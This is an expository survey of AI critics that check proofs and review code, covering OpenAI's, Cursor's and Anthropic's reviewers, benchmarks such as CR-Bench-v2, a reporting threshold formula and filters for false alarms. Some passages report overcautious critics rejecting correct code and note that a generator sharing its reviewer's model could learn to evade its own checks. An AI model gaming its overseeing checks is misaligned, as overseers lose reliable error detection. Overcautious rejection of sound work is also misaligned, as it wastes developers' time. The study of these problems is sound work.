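With a false-alarm rate of just 3%, a sound proof would fail 86% of the time. The search can still succeed because it needs only one proof to pass. If the pool contained 20 sound proofs, there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed. False alarms therefore mostly waste compute. To measure proof quality in smaller experiments, Shao and colleagues instead used a majority vote over eight or 32 critiques.

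Missed flaws are more dangerous, because the search stops at the first proof that passes. An error that each check catches only 5% of the time would escape all 64 checks in about 4% of cases. But if a round produced 512 proofs with such an error, about 19 of them would pass. A larger search gives more flawed proofs a chance to pass, and those that do tend to contain the errors that the critic is worst at finding.

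This does not seem to have happened often in the competitions. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real flaws in the proofs that did not fully solve a problem. But the checks all came from the model that wrote the proofs, so they probably shared its blind spots.

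## Code review in real repositories

A change to a large codebase is harder for a critic to judge than a competition proof, which it can check from the text alone, because the change depends on other code and on what its author meant to do. Developers usually submit such a change as a pull request, and colleagues review it before merging it into the shared code. A critic often sees only the diff, the list of lines that the pull request adds and removes.

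*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. GPT-5.2 flagged expressions in a pull request as failing on Python versions older than 2.7. This matters only if the project still supports those versions. The diff did not show whether it does, and a human annotator labelled the comment as noise. The known bug was elsewhere in the pull request, in code for deleting a database index. That code searched for any index on certain columns and crashed if the same columns also had a uniqueness constraint, because the search then found two matches.

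Unclear intent causes similar trouble. Removing a check for empty input may be a mistake or the purpose of the change, and the diff looks the same either way.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, however many bugs it could find. They therefore accepted slightly lower recall in OpenAI's code reviewer in exchange for higher precision.

### When a complaint is worth reporting

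Trębacz and colleagues express this choice as a rule. The expected value of showing a complaint to a developer is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

and the complaint is worth reporting if the result is positive. Suppose catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking the complaint takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 15 minutes in lost concentration and trust. If the complaint has a probability *p* of being correct, the condition is

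60p − 5 − 15(1 − p) > 0

which holds when *p* is above 20/75, or about 27%. In general, the threshold is the checking cost plus the false-alarm cost, divided by the cost saved plus the false-alarm cost. The table shows how it moves with other invented figures, all in minutes.

| Complaint | Saved if correct | Checking | False alarm | Report above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
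| Bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 20 | 15 | 47% |
| Ordinary bug, impatient reader | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Serious security flaw | 600 | 5 | 15 | 3% |
| Nitpick | 5 | 5 | 15 | never |

The last row describes a nitpick. Even if the critic is certain, checking the complaint takes 5 minutes and saves only 5 minutes, so greater accuracy can't make the complaint worthwhile. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

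The rule works only if the critic's confidence is accurate. At 40% confidence, an ordinary bug report should gain 10 minutes on average. If the critic is right only 20% of the time, each report instead loses an average of 5 minutes. Larger inference budgets improved the calibration of OpenAI's reviewer, which is therefore useful even when the reviewer finds no additional bugs.

The formula also simplifies by treating each complaint separately. At a threshold of 3%, a developer could see more than 30 false warnings for every real security flaw. The developer would probably stop reading long before that, and the harm from each further false alarm would include the real bugs that go unread.

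Teams differ in which findings they want reported. OpenAI's reviewer accepts written guidelines, which can limit it to the most critical and certain problems or have it share as many findings as possible. Changing the guidelines trades recall against precision. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of the model for programming, improved both.

### Opening other files and running code

Most earlier code reviewers received only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. Reviews were fast, but the critic could not see how a change affected code that depended on it. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

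In the Django example, a critic with access to the repository could look up the supported Python versions and drop the complaint. It could also follow the index search into the function that fails when there are two matches.

OpenAI also had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the diff and a default prompt, made many high-impact comments but raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to favour precision, made comments that were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. The two reviewers differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the training contributed. It also does not measure recall, because nobody had a complete list of the bugs in those changes.

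### A more sensitive critic for training

OpenAI uses separate critics for training its code generator and for reviewing developers' code. During training, Trębacz and colleagues want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept some oversensitivity. No developer has to read the complaints, so checking them takes almost no time, and a false alarm wastes only part of the training signal. If the reporting rule counted 0 minutes for checking and 5 minutes for a false alarm, the threshold for an ordinary bug would fall from 27% to 8%.

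The training critic can also receive extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer this from incomplete descriptions and changing conventions, so an objection that would be safe with a full specification may only be a guess.

False alarms still do harm in training. A generator that learns to satisfy an oversensitive critic may write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate the people who later use it. OpenAI's generator and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the generator could also learn to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly, so they compare how developers respond to comments on human-written and model-written code.

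### What developers did with the comments

OpenAI runs the reviewer on all of its own pull requests, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive.

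These figures show that developers find many of the comments worth acting on. They do not measure the reviewer's precision, because developers may accept a harmless but unnecessary suggestion, especially since Codex often makes the edit for them, and they may leave a real bug for later or decide it is not worth fixing.

The figures also don't measure recall, because a missed bug produces no comment. This limits the comparison between 46% and 53%, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. If the generator and reviewer shared a blind spot, the reviewer would not comment on the bugs it caused, and the share of comments leading to changes would not fall.

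Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, since teams may treat a review without complaints as a guarantee. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious bug, and the critic catches half of these but also raises false alarms on 5% of sound changes. About 5.5% of the changes it passes would still contain a serious bug. A human reviewer who independently catches half of the bugs would halve that risk again. If the team drops human review because the critic found nothing, as many bugs will escape as when people reviewed the code without the critic.

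The best evidence against this worry would be fewer bugs in the finished code. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, but they give no numbers and no comparison with similar teams that did not use the reviewer.

### Multi-pass review at Cursor and Anthropic

Two other companies have described how they combine several passes over the same pull request. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, explains the method behind the code reviewer of Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. The version that Cursor released in July 2025 worked as follows:

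1. Eight passes looked for bugs in parallel, each with the parts of the diff in a different order.
2. The program grouped similar reports and dropped any bug that only one pass had found.
3. It merged each group into one description and removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings.
4. A separate model checked the remaining reports for false alarms.
5. The program removed bugs it had already reported in earlier runs.

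Kaplan calls the second step majority voting, but the description matches a rule that at least two of eight passes must agree. Shuffling the diff encourages different lines of reasoning, which should make the passes less likely to share mistakes.

Cursor got its largest gains in autumn 2025 by replacing this fixed sequence with an agent, a model that could call tools and decide where to look more closely. Earlier prompts had to restrain the model, but the agent was too cautious, so the developers told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and lean towards reporting possible problems.

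Cursor measures progress by the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the author fixes before merging, as judged by a language model. From July 2025 to January 2026, this rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the number of bugs reported per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The number of resolved bugs per run therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Greater selectivity alone can't explain the higher rate, because the reviewer would then have reported fewer bugs. Newer models became available over the same period, so the redesign may not account for all of the improvement.

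In a later comparison, Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, applied a similar measure to comments by six products on public repositories.

| Reviewer | Comments resolved | Pull requests analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 49% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 31% | 21,031 |

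Cursor produced this ranking of its competitors, and each product reviewed different code for different users. A reviewer can also raise its resolution rate by omitting doubtful comments. Zhao treats every unresolved comment as a false positive, although some may point to real bugs that the author chose not to fix.

Cursor later let Bugbot propose its own fixes, and developers merged more than 35% of them. Offering fixes could raise the resolution rate without making Bugbot's complaints more accurate, because a ready-made fix is easier to accept than a complaint.

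Anthropic's Code Review spends much more on each pull request. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that searches for bugs in parallel, tries to verify them, and ranks them by severity. Larger changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers questioned whether this is practical for teams that merge many changes.

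One of Anthropic's examples is a one-line change to a production service that would have broken its authentication. The engineer said they would not have caught it. In another case, the system reviewed a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. It found an existing bug in neighbouring code, where a type mismatch silently erased stored encryption keys at every synchronisation.

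At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

This last figure is not a false-complaint rate, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 AI review comments at the software company Atlassian, and only 557 had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If engineers at Anthropic also leave most comments unrated, the true share of incorrect findings could be several times higher.

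### Searching for bugs that people missed

*CR-Bench-v2* is built from bugs that developers eventually found and fixed in open-source Python projects. Pereira and colleagues use git blame, which shows the change that last touched each line, to trace each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They keep a bug only if the lines of its fix lead back to a single pull request.

The main tests use 174 bugs from 11 projects, including 63 from Django. The original pull requests had received 36 comments on average, but the bugs were still merged, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the easier bugs that human reviewers would have caught. Git blame can also identify the wrong change, for example if someone has reformatted a faulty line since it was written. When that happens, no reviewer could find the bug in the diff.

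Pereira and colleagues report two measures. The detection rate is the share of pull requests where at least one comment identifies the known bug. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that identify the known bug or make another valid point. Three language models judged the same comments, and the table gives their average scores.

| Reviewer | Detection, one pass | Detection, with self-reflection | Usefulness, one pass | Usefulness, with self-reflection |
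|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | – | 78.0% | – |

In self-reflection, the model revises its own review, with instructions to look mainly for missed bugs, remove only obvious false alarms and keep a complaint when in doubt. The usefulness rate rose for all four models, although such instructions would normally lower precision. The gain in detection was statistically clear in 8 of 12 combinations of model and judge, but in none of the three involving GPT-5.2.

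The best reviewers found about a third of the known bugs. They did better on severe ones, with detection rates of 46% for GPT-5.2 and 49% for GPT-5-mini after self-reflection. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments counted as useful. A team that judged it only by its comments might not notice how many bugs it missed.

With self-reflection, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.2 on detection but trailed it by 17 points on usefulness. This gap varied with the judge, from 2 points with GPT-5.4 to 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges' ratings of GPT-5-mini's comments ranged from nearly all useful to mostly noise, though all three rated GPT-5.2 higher.

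People found the task difficult too. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments written by GPT-5.2, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72% of the comments.

The usefulness rate is also a generous measure. The judges could count valid points about style or performance as useful, and they had instructions to label comments as noise only if they were really annoying or unhelpful. GPT-5.2 with self-reflection wrote about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests, or nine per pull request. It found about 57 known bugs, one for every 28 comments. If each comment took 5 minutes to check, a developer would spend 140 minutes to find one known bug. Some of the other comments probably described real bugs outside the answer key, but a developer who wants few interruptions would not want nine comments per pull request.

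None of the four models in the table could open other files or run code, and the strongest of them, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. In the Django test by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could run code and caught just over half of the wrong changes with few false alarms. The two results are not directly comparable, because in the Django test the model judged an attempted fix for a known problem. But they suggest that a third is too low an estimate for newer reviewers with tools, at least on some tasks.

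### Planted bugs and real pull requests

Many tests of code reviewers plant bugs in short programs because this gives a reliable answer key. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested how well such results carry over to real code, using 100 planted bugs, such as missing input checks and off-by-one errors, and 50 real bug-fix pull requests from eight well-known projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored an ordinary F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

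The researchers consider diff length the main reason. The planted bugs had a median diff of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real pull requests, and scores were much lower on long diffs. But only 102 of the 150 samples had diffs under 50 lines, and these included all 100 planted bugs, whose diffs were at most 40 lines. At most two real pull requests were therefore among the short diffs, so comparing short and long diffs is almost the same as comparing planted bugs and real pull requests. The comparison cannot show whether shortening a real diff would help.

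The answer key for the real pull requests is a bigger problem. The researchers extracted it automatically from the lines that each fix removed or changed. They do not say whether they reversed the fixes before showing them to the models. If they did not, the models were looking for a bug in the change that repaired it. Even a reversed fix may include unrelated edits, which the answer key would count as bugs.

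A second test in the same paper supports this doubt. On 50 real pull requests for which people had written the expected comments, Haiku reached an F1 score of 0.364, with 41% recall and 33% precision. That is less than half its score on planted bugs but more than five times its score with the automatic answer key. Real code is harder to review than code with planted bugs, but probably not by the factor of 13 in the headline result.

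A precision of 33% is also acceptable under the reporting rule, because it is just above the 27% threshold for an ordinary bug. On the same pull requests, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly higher precision, at 35%, but found only 22% of the expected problems. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Sonnet reports problems more conservatively. All models received the same prompt, taken from the review product of VibeOps, where one of the researchers works. A prompt that encouraged Sonnet to report more might narrow the gap in problems found.

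Kumar and colleagues also report that adding a second model's findings to Haiku's lowered F1 from 0.365 to between 0.304 and 0.333, and conclude that combining models does not help. But recall also fell, from 29% to at most 23%, which cannot happen if the combined review keeps everything Haiku found and the same rules decide what counts as a match. The researchers must have counted matches differently in the two cases, so this result is not evidence against combining reviewers.

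### Asking for a fix makes critics reject more correct code

Developers usually want an explanation and a suggested fix as well as a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that asking a critic for an explanation and a fix can make it reject more correct code, an effect they call overcorrection. They gave five models a description of a short Python function and either a correct or a faulty version of it, then asked them to judge, without running the code, whether it met the description.

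The table shows the false-alarm rate on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61% | 48% | 74% |

Asking models to explain their verdicts had mixed effects. Asking them to propose a fix as well raised false alarms above the verdict-only level for every model, on this set and on two others. The models became stricter but caught few additional bugs. On MBPP, when GPT-4o had to give both an explanation and a fix, it accepted almost no faulty programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184, which is at least 14 additional false alarms for each additional bug caught.

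Of the false rejections, 48% were based on a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the description, 13% on a supposed boundary error, and 12% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Sometimes the explanation did not support the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check all five models' answers for such contradictions, and it found 61 in its own. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the program and then written an explanation that favoured accepting it. A simple check for contradictions could remove such rejections before anyone reads them.

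These results do not conflict with the benefits of reasoning before a verdict, because the prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not improve the verdict. Most of the models are also old, and the problems are much simpler than a real pull request. The high false-alarm rates partly reflect vague problem descriptions. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a problem can have several valid interpretations, while the answer key accepts only one.

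One proposed filter uses the critic's suggested fix as evidence. When a critic rejects a program and supplies a replacement, the filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on further tests written by GPT-4o. If both pass and behave the same, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original. It also accepts the original if the original passes and the replacement fails. The rejection stands if the original fails and the replacement passes.

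On MBPP, the filter reduced the average false-alarm rate from 69% to 29%, with at most a small increase in missed bugs for any model. This result overstates how well the filter would work in a real repository, because the benchmark's own tests largely determine which programs are correct, so the filter has access to much of the answer. In a real project, the code has usually passed the existing tests before review begins, and the remaining bugs are the ones those tests don't cover. The filter would have to rely mostly on the further tests, which are less reliable when the critic is uncertain about what the code should do.

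### Filtering out unsupported comments

*HalluJudge* uses a language model to check review comments without running any code. The model reads the diff and a comment, then scores from 0 to 4 how poorly the diff supports the comment. In one example, a reviewer recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value from a web request, which works only if the value is wrapped in Java's `Optional` type. The diff called `.length()` on the same value, which showed that it was an ordinary string. HalluJudge identified the mismatch and gave the comment the worst score.

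Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested the HalluJudge filter on 143 comments that three models had written about Atlassian pull requests. Human annotators considered 32 of them (22%) unsupported by the diff. The best version of HalluJudge used Gemini 3 to explore arguments for and against each comment, and reached an F1 score of 0.85. A simpler prompt scored 0.82 and cost less than a cent per comment.

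HalluJudge's results were much weaker when the researchers compared its judgments with developers' reactions. Of the 557 comments with a reaction, 370 (66%) had a thumbs-up. Depending on the version, 67% to 72% of the comments HalluJudge would have kept had a thumbs-up, which is barely better than showing every comment. It would also have removed 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked.

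The version with the simpler prompt and Gemini 3 would have removed about 209 comments, of which roughly 130 had a thumbs-up and 79 a thumbs-down. Developers may approve of a false comment that sounds convincing, so some of the 130 may have deserved removal. But if the reactions are even roughly accurate, the filter would have discarded more good comments than bad ones.

Its definition of an unsupported comment probably explains part of this. A claim counts as unsupported if the diff does not fully establish it, even if the claim is true. This suits a critic that sees only the diff, but not one that can search the repository. Anthropic's warning about the erased encryption keys concerned neighbouring code, so a filter that saw only the diff might have removed the warning. A filter for a critic that can search the repository needs access to the same files and, ideally, the ability to run the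 same code.
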